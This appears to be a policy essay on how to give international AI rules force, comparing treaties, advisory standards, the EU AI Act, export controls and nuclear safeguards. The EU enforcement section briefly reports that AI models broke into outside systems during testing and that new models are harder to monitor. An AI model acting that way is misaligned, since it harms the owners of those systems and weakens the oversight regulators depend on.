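K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from a British research programme, adds that non-binding agreements attract more participants because they carry no built-in penalty for ignoring them. It calls UNESCO's AI recommendations, which apply to all 194 member states, among the most inclusive and "theoretically effective" of the instruments it surveyed. But without a penalty, governments that intend to ignore a standard will also sign it, so broad participation does not guarantee compliance.

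A voluntary code can have little effect on national policy, as an example from health care shows. The World Health Organization adopted a code on recruiting health workers from abroad, and researchers interviewed informants in four high-income countries eleven months later and again after four years. Both times, most informants reported no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result of the code, according to *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment*. The code may have had slower or less direct effects that such interviews would miss, but four years is a very long time in AI development.

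Attempting a treaty is also risky because negotiations can fail. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* recounts that UN talks on a plastics treaty failed for a second time in August 2025, after twelve days without progress on the text.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

The broadest statistical test of whether treaties work appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2022. Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties, as Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They then statistically combined the results of 82 higher-quality studies, covering 53 treaties, in a meta-analysis.

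The studies measured different outcomes, from trade flows to child labour. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (the uncertainty in the estimate). For example, if a treaty raised trade by 10 percent with a standard error of 4 percentage points, the Z-statistic would be 2.5. This puts every result on one scale, but it measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance rather than how large it is, so a small effect in a large dataset can have a higher Z-statistic than a large effect in a small dataset.

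Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall, and some seemed to do harm. The worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, after which child labour appeared to increase.

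For treaties outside trade and finance, the team compared four features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, which meant consequences such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's governing bodies, was associated with better results. This weakens the case for the managerial school, which relies heavily on transparency, and for AI agreements that consist mainly of reporting and audits.

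Treaties from smaller negotiating forums also tended to do better. Effects were largest around the time of signing, much smaller at ratification and absent when the treaty entered into force. The team takes this as evidence that treaties work through the negotiations and the expectations they create. If so, an advisory standard that governments negotiated just as seriously might achieve much of the same effect. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change course, in which case signing would not have caused the change.

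### How much the meta-analysis can prove

The finding about enforcement rests on very few treaties. Yun, in *Most international treaties are ineffective, Canadian study finds*, reports how many had enforcement mechanisms:

| Field | Treaties studied | With enforcement mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security, taken together | 28 | 0 |

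Only some of the 28 treaties in the last row were security treaties, and none of those had an enforcement mechanism. The comparison outside trade and finance therefore depends on two environmental treaties and cannot show whether enforcement improves security treaties. The review also excluded bilateral agreements, including those on arms control between Washington and Moscow, so the data contain no counterpart to an American–Chinese agreement on AI.

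Selection is a problem here too. Governments may accept strong penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to keep, which would make enforcement look more useful than it is. Or they may insist on penalties where they most fear cheating, which would make it look less useful. The figures alone cannot separate these possibilities. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply in an earlier dispute about selection, argues that a treaty can both attract states that were going to comply anyway and hold them to it afterwards. So evidence of selection does not prove that treaties are useless. The problem could be extreme for an AI treaty. If a hundred countries without a frontier developer joined a treaty limiting frontier training, compliance would be nearly perfect, but it would be almost no evidence that the treaty had changed anyone's behavior.

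Trade may also be a poor guide to other fields. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that trade partners exchange benefits, so each has a reason to complain when another cheats. A government that mistreats its own citizens does not injure its treaty partners in the same way. In disarmament, every state has an interest in the others complying, so independent inspection matters a great deal. AI safety rules resemble disarmament in this respect, though, as in trade, states could withhold something valuable, such as chips or market access.

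The outcomes also differ in kind. Economists can count exports every month, but a security treaty's success may mean that something terrible never happens. The project's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, focused the review on health and the social conditions that affect it. These outcomes are a reasonable test of a human rights treaty, but a much less direct test of whether a rival has stopped building a weapon. The plan does strengthen the enforcement finding in one way, because it shows that the researchers had decided beforehand to compare treaties by enforcement mechanism and did not just stumble on the pattern.

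Other research is inconclusive. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic rewards and then ignore them, but Nielsen and Simmons had earlier found almost no evidence of such rewards after countries ratified four prominent human rights treaties. *Network Context and the Effectiveness of International Agreements* found that the success of defence cooperation agreements depends on the other ties around the two partners. However, those agreements promote joint activities such as military exercises and do not require rivals to give anything up.

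An enforcement clause may also fail in practice. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had one, and in 2008 its members briefly suspended Greece from carbon trading for failing to set up a required system to track its emissions. But Insurance Journal (2015) reported that the sanctions could not force countries to make the cuts they had promised. Penalties seem easier to use against a government that lacks a reporting system than against one that has decided the main obligation is too expensive.

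The meta-analysis is therefore decent evidence that a treaty relying on reporting alone probably would not achieve much, but weak evidence that adding penalties would make an AI treaty work. It did not compare treaties with advisory standards, so it gives no reason to think an advisory standard would do better.

### Choosing a form for an AI rule

Drafters can start by asking what a country or its companies would gain by breaking the rule while everyone else kept it. If they would gain almost nothing, an advisory standard is usually enough. A shared format for incident reports is an example, because a developer that used its own format would mainly make its reports harder to read. Making such a standard binding would delay it and probably lose some participants.

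If a government could gain by cheating, drafters should compare that gain with the expected penalty, counting only consequences that other parties would actually impose. A binding treaty makes sense when the expected penalty exceeds the gain. When it doesn't, drafters can improve detection, find a stronger penalty or make the rule less demanding. A demanding rule with no penalty is risky because it would restrain the governments that take their obligations seriously and leave the others free to overtake them.

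The cost of compliance matters separately from the temptation to cheat. A poor country might be willing to follow a testing rule but unable to afford a testing institute. The managerial school's remedy of money, training and a longer deadline is right for this case. If no country can comply however much it spends, as with a requirement to prove alignment, a binding duty would put every party in breach at once. An advisory standard on what evidence to collect is more sensible until a method exists.

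How quickly technical details change determines whether they belong in a treaty or an advisory standard. Governments can adopt a framework treaty with general duties and add protocols later, but each protocol normally needs its own ratification. The tobacco treaty's protocol on illicit trade was adopted in 2012 but took effect only in 2018, according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. If the computation needed for a given AI ability kept falling by a factor of three a year, it would fall by a factor of 729 over those six years, and a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to come down to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP to cover the same ability.

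Technical annexes can be changed faster than the treaty itself. Chayes and Chayes describe treaties whose parties can change an annex by vote, usually with a special majority. The change then binds all parties, though states often have the right to opt out. Aviation safety rules work roughly this way. An AI treaty could set out the lasting duties in its main text, such as giving notice of large training runs, admitting inspectors and accepting consequences, and put the compute threshold and the list of tests in an annex.

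Changing a compute cap is a political decision, even if the cap is set in a technical annex. Lowering it by a factor of ten could close down a national industry, and a government that could opt out of the change probably would. Opt-outs do little harm to a reporting format but would defeat a cap, so the countries with the largest developers would have to consent to each change. The treaty should specify what happens if they cannot agree. For example, the cap could fall automatically on a fixed schedule unless they vote to stop it. The cap also has to be set at the right level. Members of the international whaling convention kept to their quotas, but the whale population still crashed because the quotas were too high.

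Finally, drafters have to decide which states must join for the rule to work. Downs and colleagues suggest that a small group of committed states may be able to agree on deeper obligations and enforce them, and the PNAS finding on forum size weakly supports this. For frontier training, a first treaty needs the countries that have the leading developers and enough chips to build a rival, and few others. But the group cannot leave out an awkward state that has those chips, because that state may be the main reason for having the treaty.

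Applied to some rules that governments might consider, the procedure gives these results:

| Possible rule | Cost of complying | Gain from cheating | Speed of change | Parties needed | Suitable form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common format for incident reports | Low | Very small | Moderate | As many as possible | Advisory standard |
| Evidence that a model is aligned | Unknown; proof is impossible today | Large | Fast | Countries with frontier developers | Advisory standard for now |
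| No AI authority over nuclear launch | Low | Probably small | Slow | Nuclear powers | Short treaty, with no annex |
| Notice of large training runs | Low | Moderate | Fast | Countries with large computing clusters | Framework treaty, with the threshold in an annex |
| Outside testing before release | Moderate, mostly delay | Large in a close race | Fast | Countries with frontier developers | Framework treaty with penalties, and test methods in an annex |
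| Cap on training compute | Very high | Very large | Fast | Every country able to exceed it | Treaty with verification and strong penalties; no opting out of changes to the cap |

Negotiators could write these as separate agreements so that the hard ones do not delay the easy ones. But governments might then sign only the easy ones. To reduce that risk, negotiators could make some benefit of the easy agreements, such as access to shared test results, depend on joining the hard ones by a set date.

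## Giving an advisory standard consequences

Ignoring an advisory standard can have consequences even if the body that publishes it has no power to punish anyone, as long as a regulator, bank or trading partner treats those who fall short differently. This already happens in three older fields, and since August 2026 the European Union has done something similar for AI.

| Field | Who writes the standard | Who judges compliance | Who imposes the consequence | What the violator can lose |
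|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | ICAO, the UN aviation agency | ICAO's auditors and national regulators | National regulators | New air routes |
| Finance | Financial Action Task Force | The task force | Mostly banks and investors | Foreign capital |
| Trade | Codex and other standards bodies | World Trade Organization (WTO) panels | The country that won the case | Trade concessions |
| EU AI law | Experts who draft codes and technical standards | The European Commission's AI Office | The Commission | Money, or access to the EU market |

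### Aviation

ICAO sets safety standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines and airports. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls the standards "presumptively binding" on ICAO's members, but ICAO does not punish a country that falls short. It usually offers help instead. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) recounts that after a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

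The penalty comes from national regulators. In the United States it works like this:

1. The FAA assesses whether a country's aviation authority meets ICAO standards. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* looks at the authority's ability to supervise, and does not rate individual airlines.
2. The FAA usually visits the country and works through a checklist of eight elements, such as its aviation laws. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change*, it can also use reliable outside evidence instead of a visit. The FAA (2000) named ICAO as one possible source.
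3. It places the country in Category 1 if the authority meets the standards and Category 2 if it does not, and publishes the result.
4. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones.

The Flight Safety Foundation reported that the FAA downgraded Costa Rica, which had been in Category 1 since 1996, after an assessment in October 2018. By April 2025 Costa Rica was back in Category 1 and Bangladesh was in Category 2, according to the FAA's list of country ratings. The penalty is mild, which probably makes the FAA more willing to use it. It also falls on airlines that may be safe, which gives them a reason to press their government for a better regulator.

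Trager and colleagues point out that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of this drop, so we can't tell from the figures how much the standards or the penalties contributed.

### The money-laundering grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publishes 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing, and evaluates how well countries follow them. A country that falls short but agrees to improve goes on its "grey list". One that does not cooperate goes on the blacklist, and FATF asks other countries to take countermeasures against it.

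Grey-listing can force banks to spend more on checking customers from the listed country, even though it does not itself restrict any transaction. Some banks decide that serving these customers is no longer worth the expense. Investors also use the list as a quick guide to risk.

It is hard to measure how much money a country loses this way, because the weak institutions that put it on the list may also deter investors. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, tried to separate the effect of listing from that of weak institutions. They collected quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 89 countries, mostly emerging and developing economies, and assembled 2,842 variables that might also affect capital flows, derived from data such as credit ratings, exchange rates and American interest rates.

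An ordinary regression cannot handle so many variables well. Kida and Paetzold used a machine learning method called lasso, which chooses the coefficients that minimise

average squared error + λ × (sum of the coefficients' absolute values)

The second term makes every extra variable costly, so lasso sets the coefficients of the less useful ones to zero. A higher λ removes more of them. They applied the method in three steps:

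1. Use lasso to find the variables that predict capital inflows.
2. Use it again to find the variables that predict grey-listing.
3. Run an ordinary regression of inflows on grey-listing, controlling for every variable that either step selected.

The second step catches variables that strongly predict listing but only weakly predict inflows. Leaving them out could bias the result.

They estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6 percent of quarterly GDP, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5 percent. A country that produces $100 billion a year, or $25 billion a quarter, would therefore receive about $1.9 billion less per quarter around the time of its listing.

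The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The main estimate covers three quarters on either side of the announcement, and it falls to 4.8 percent when the window is cut to one quarter on either side. Missing data left only 28 grey-listed countries in the regression. Inflows also recovered after the initial drop, so the loss may be partly temporary.

A newer study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), found a smaller effect, with banking and capital inflows falling by an estimated 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million in the same example. The estimate is meant to isolate the effect of the formal listing from adjustments that banks had already made during the evaluation, which may explain some of the difference. Only 40 to 70 percent of the loss reversed once a country left the list, perhaps because banks are slow to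 rebuild relationships they have ended.

Governments seem to respond to this pressure. Trager and colleagues cite FATF figures showing that 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. But nobody knows whether money laundering fell as a result, and Lagarda and Verastegui caution that their findings do not show whether it did. An AI standard could have the same problem if governments passed the required laws to get off a list and then tested models badly. FATF now tries to assess results as well as laws, and an AI body would need to do the same.

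### Trade law

The Codex food standards are voluntary, but WTO agreements give them legal weight. Two agreements, one on food safety and animal and plant health and the other on technical rules for products, require governments to base their rules on relevant international standards where these exist. A rule that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the agreement if another country challenges it. A government that wants a stricter food safety rule needs a scientific justification, and one that departs from a product standard needs a good reason, such as evidence that the standard would not achieve the government's aim.

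Peru used this to win a case about sardines in 2002. European law reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, while the Codex standard allowed it for other species with a qualifier, as in "Pacific sardines". The WTO's judges held that the EU should have based its rule on the Codex standard, although Codex could not have made the EU adopt it.

If the losing government keeps its rule, the winner can get permission to retaliate. The EU kept a ban on hormone-treated beef that the WTO had ruled against, so in 1999 the United States imposed extra tariffs on about $117 million worth of European goods a year. The system has been weaker since December 2019, when its appeals body stopped working after the United States blocked new appointments. Losing countries can now stall cases by appealing to that body.

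This mechanism could easily weaken AI safety, because it puts pressure on governments whose rules are stricter than the standard but not on governments that have no rules. If an international body published a weak standard for testing AI, a country that required better tests of imported models might have to defend those tests against the claim that they are a trade barrier.

A government that restricted AI imports on safety grounds would have some good defences. Trade law lets governments protect life, health and their essential security, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a pretext for protecting their own industry. Trager and colleagues think these exceptions would permit restrictions on AI from countries with poor regulation, though they acknowledge that lawyers still debate whether trade law covers AI at all.

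### The EU AI Act

The AI Act starts with legal duties and uses more detailed standards to spell out how to meet them. Nemko, a testing and certification company, summarises the duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also:

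- evaluate their models, and assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack

They must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model.

These duties are general, so a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it meets its duties, while other companies have to show this another way, which is likely to be more work and less certain. The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed. European technical standards work in a similar way, because the law presumes that a company following an officially recognised standard meets the requirements that standard covers. These standards matter most for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but the EU has postponed the rules for these systems to December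 2027.

The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore owe €1.5 billion, or about eleven days' sales. If it expected to earn more than this by releasing a model early, it might still choose to do so and pay the fine.

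The Commission's stronger threat is to restrict a model or remove it from the European market. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues". If these fail, it can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, and require the company to reduce risks. Removing the model comes after these steps.

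The office has stayed near the bottom of this ladder since its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026:

- **24 August:** It sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 companies, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, which gives the date as 1 September.
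- **11 September:** A Commission spokesman warned that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).
- **October:** The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of the incidents in which their models had broken into outside systems.
- **November:** Its questions also covered how the companies had changed their safety practices, and reports that new models are harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).
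- **Early December:** Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Officially it was still assessing their replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

By then the Commission had announced no fines and removed no models, but four months is too soon to call this a failure. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this with the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission's early cases under that law brought no fines in the first year, but platforms began to take their duties more seriously once they saw the Commission demand information and publish preliminary findings.

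The possible cases against OpenAI and Anthropic face a more basic difficulty, because the Act exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk, but Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers contest this reading. If the exemption applies, the Act may not cover a model's dangerous behaviour until the model is on the market. An open letter that Uuk summarises identifies another weakness, which is that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to build up its own capacity to check these declarations.

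### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose certifying countries on AI, using methods from aviation and finance. A new International AI Organization would develop minimum standards, and a country would earn a certificate by writing them into its own law and showing that it could enforce them.

One version would require each country to license frontier models above a compute threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data centre that sold computing power to an unlicensed developer could lose its licence.

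As well as barring imports that contained AI from uncertified countries, certified ones could stop exporting advanced chips and models to them.

Countries would have several reasons to join besides avoiding these restrictions. Those with frontier developers could protect trade secrets by keeping their own regulators in charge. A country that could not afford a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, though it would still have to punish violations itself.

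Governments often hope that others will enforce a standard, since any country that cuts off trade also loses by it. The most original part of the proposal addresses this problem: a country could have to adopt the trade restrictions as a condition of its own certificate. If it kept trading freely with an uncertified country, it could be excluded too. Enforcement usually requires countries to coordinate, but under this scheme members would have to coordinate to avoid it.

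The system would depend heavily on its largest markets. Suppose complying costs a country 15 a year, and its AI companies earn 40 a year from sales to certified countries. The country does better to comply than to lose those sales. But if 30 of the 40 comes from one large market and that market leaves the scheme, exclusion costs only 10, so the country will probably leave as well. Its departure makes membership less valuable to everyone else. Trager and colleagues warn of a cascade like this if a key state left.

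AI is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. People can use a foreign model over the internet, and a customs officer cannot tell which model helped to design an imported car. Forestry certifiers handle a similar problem by tracing wood from the forest to the shop, but files are much easier to copy than logs. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control and say that export controls would have to evolve. The scheme would probably work best for chips and for paid access to large models, which relatively few companies supply.

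### Export controls and the June 2026 withdrawal

In June 2026 the US government used export controls against a US AI developer. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that particular exports need a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving access to its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. That night Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.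 Presumably it could not separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough.

The department lifted the controls about three weeks later, and Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In October a Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concluded that the voluntary framework had in practice become a licensing system.

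The case shows that a government with power over a developer can withdraw a frontier model within hours, but not that export controls can enforce a safety standard, because the government never published a standard that the models had failed. It did not publish the order either, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Other developers therefore could not tell how to avoid the same treatment. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the export control bureau later told Congress other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

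The legal basis is also uncertain. Export law normally governs transfers of technology, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to apply that law to people who merely use a model. A court might reject this reading of the law.

Export controls would work better as a penalty if the government tied them to a public test. It could, for example, require a licence for any model that had not passed an agreed evaluation, with a deadline for the licensing decision and a right of appeal. Foreign governments would still have reason to worry, because in June their citizens and companies lost access to the models overnight, and those governments had no say in the decision or in when access would return.

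### Bills in the US Congress

A statute could supply the published rules that the June order lacked. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. A single violation lasting a year would cost at most about $91 million, which a large developer could easily afford. Several violations at once could cost more.

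Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three other proposals, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so Congress would have to add some before the act could make an international standard compulsory.

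None of these is law, and bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and would have to be reintroduced. But Congress could use a bill with binding rules to write an international standard into American law. For instance, it could require the new regulator to use internationally agreed test methods, or make the audits in the White House accord mandatory. American developers would then have to follow those rules even if the United States never signed a treaty.

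### Who can ignore exclusion

The evidence that exclusion works comes mainly from countries with limited economic power. When Kida and Paetzold wrote, the grey list included Barbados, Ghana and Pakistan, and the blacklist contained only Iran and North Korea. Their analysis left out China, partly because of its size. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss of capital was concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade. This evidence doesn't show that the same pressure would change policy in the United States or China.

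With AI, the countries that most need to follow the rules are also the hardest to exclude. A government that banned American models would deprive its own companies of some of the best AI available, and the United States could retaliate. China has a huge domestic market and is trying to build its own chip supply. Either country might consider exclusion a minor loss compared with the advantage of winning an AI race.

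Other governments still have some influence over large states. In March 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, China and the EU grounded the model before the FAA did. They had no power over the FAA, but they could decide what flew in their own airspace. The AI Act gives the EU similar power over American developers, regardless of the US government's position on global governance. A developer can avoid the Act only by giving up European customers. This pressure is strongest on products that a company wants to sell abroad, and much weaker on a model that it keeps for its own research or supplies only to its government.

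FATF also raises a problem of fairness, because the G7 created it and many of the countries that lose capital when it lists them had no part in designing it. Trager and colleagues propose reserving seats on the AI organisation's board for countries without frontier developers, alongside those with the most advanced industries. But the penalties would still come from the national laws of the countries with the largest markets and the most chips. If one of them spared an ally or punished a rival, the board could object but could not make that country open or close its market.

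## What the nuclear agency can compel and what it only recommends

In aviation, finance and trade, punishment comes from national governments or from markets. In 1946 the United States proposed a much stronger arrangement for nuclear technology, in which an international authority would run the dangerous plants and no great power could block the punishment of a violator. The plan failed, and the IAEA, which governments founded in 1957, can inspect but has little power to punish. Most of its safety rules are only advice.

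### The Baruch Plan

The American delegate, a financier named Bernard Baruch, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. This would have made inspection simpler, because only the Authority could lawfully have run a plant that made bomb material. Finding anyone else's plant would have been enough to prove a violation.

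Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a penalty. Baruch wanted "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy. A country that seized one of the proposed Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working.

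Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own law, and the Security Council veto would stay. On 30 December the Commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

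The veto was the most public disagreement but probably not the most important one. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call it strategically irrelevant. If a great power had broken the treaty, the others would have had to decide whether to go to war, and they could have done so without the Council's permission. Zaidi and Dafoe think several other obstacles would have sunk the plan anyway:

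- **The order of the steps.** The plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium. The United States could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then abandoned the process, having given up almost nothing.
- **Secrecy.** Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed the Soviet Union to what it saw as a serious military risk.
- **Lack of interest.** Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given it up.

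Many American officials were not keen either, because they expected to keep their monopoly for years. Leslie Groves, the general who had led the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets would need another one or two decades to build a bomb (Carnegie Endowment, 2005), but they tested one in August 1949.

The Soviet Union made another proposal in 1947, which also failed. A former adviser to the French delegation, writing in the IAEA Bulletin (1986), found it very similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that governments agreed on two decades later.

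People draw different lessons for AI from this history. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The American misjudgement is at least as relevant, because a government that expects to stay ahead in AI for ten years has little reason to accept controls now, and it may be as wrong about its lead as Groves was.

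### Which rules bind whom

The IAEA's safety rules are meant to prevent accidents, while its safeguards are meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The two differ greatly in legal force.

| Function | Who is bound | Who checks | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | The agency itself and the projects it assists; advisory for everyone else | National regulators; visiting experts, if a country invites them | The agency can withdraw its assistance |
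| Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994) | Countries that have joined | The other members, from national reports | Criticism; no set penalty |
| Safeguards in NPT members without nuclear weapons | Each country, through its agreement with the agency | IAEA inspectors | A report to the Security Council |
| Safeguards in the five nuclear-weapon states of the NPT | Each country, for the facilities it offers | IAEA inspectors, at selected facilities | Little, since the country may keep its weapons anyway |

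The agency has published more than 200 safety standards. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation states in *The IAEA's International Safety Standards* that they "are not binding on states". Some say what a country "shall" do, but this applies only if the country chooses to follow the standard. Britain has used the standards as a benchmark when reviewing its own safety principles.

Article III.A.6 of the IAEA's Statute requires the agency to apply its safety standards to only two kinds of operations: its own, and those that use materials, equipment, services or information it has supplied. A country that gets a research reactor through the agency therefore has to meet the standards, and if it fails to correct a breach, the agency can stop helping and take back the equipment it supplied. The agency also employs an independent regulator to oversee its laboratories, according to World Nuclear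 News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time*. An AI agency could similarly require borrowers to meet its standards if it had something to lend, such as computing power.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety legally requires its members to have an independent regulator, assess the safety of their plants and prepare for emergencies. But members enforce these duties only through peer review. Every three years each government reports on its own performance, and the others read the report and ask questions. The reviewers do not examine individual power stations and have to trust that the reports are accurate. The IAEA refers to the convention's "incentive character".

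For *Nuclear Safety*, the US Congress's audit office (GAO) surveyed the convention's members, who considered the duties to set up strong regulators and write regular reports among the convention's most useful features. Some concerns came up about secrecy and about countries without the resources to take part. The survey is decent evidence that governments find peer review helpful, but it does not show that reactors became safer.

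One safety duty is much more specific. *Binding Agreements for Nuclear Safety* (Flakus and Johnson, 1998) describes a convention that requires members to give immediate notice of an accident if its radioactive release could affect another country's safety. Such an accident would be hard to hide. In 1986, Swedish monitors detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced anything. A dangerous AI incident inside a company, however, might leave nothing for a neighbouring country to measure.

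### How safeguards work

IAEA safeguards bind a country only if it consents to them, usually by signing a safeguards agreement, as Rockwood (2013) explains in *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards*. Joining the agency is not enough. The NPT requires its members without nuclear weapons to sign an agreement covering all their nuclear material in peaceful activities, and once they have signed, they are legally required to accept inspections.

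The country declares its material and the design of its facilities. Inspectors then check the accounts, much as an auditor checks a warehouse:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and finds 57 kg at the next stocktaking. The missing 3 kg may only be measurement error, because nobody can measure plutonium perfectly. If the measurements are uncertain by 1 percent of the 800 kg handled, or about 8 kg, inspectors could not be sure that even an 8 kg loss was real. They therefore also seal containers and install cameras.

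The agency defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as eight kilograms, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. The figure for uranium depends on how much it has been enriched. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that makes a chain reaction possible.

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
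| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 |

IAEA inspectors aim to visit often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity of nuclear material between visits. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against treating the agency's significant quantities as the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which it could hardly afford. The choice of number is therefore partly political.

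The original system concentrated on material that countries had declared. In 1997 the agency's Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which is voluntary. Countries that adopt it must also declare things like uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, sometimes with only a day's notice, and take swabs of dust that may show whether someone has enriched uranium there. Brazil, which has its own enrichment plant, long declined to sign the protocol.

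### From a finding to a penalty

Under Article XII.C of the Statute, a suspected violation goes through several stages:

1. Inspectors report it to the agency's director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 countries.
2. The Board decides by simple majority whether the country has failed to comply. No country has a veto.
3. The Board tells the country to put things right and reports it to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.
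4. If the country still does not comply, the Board can cut off technical help and ask for equipment back. Two-thirds of the members can also vote to suspend a persistent violator.
5. The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force if at least nine of its fifteen members agree and no permanent member vetoes it.

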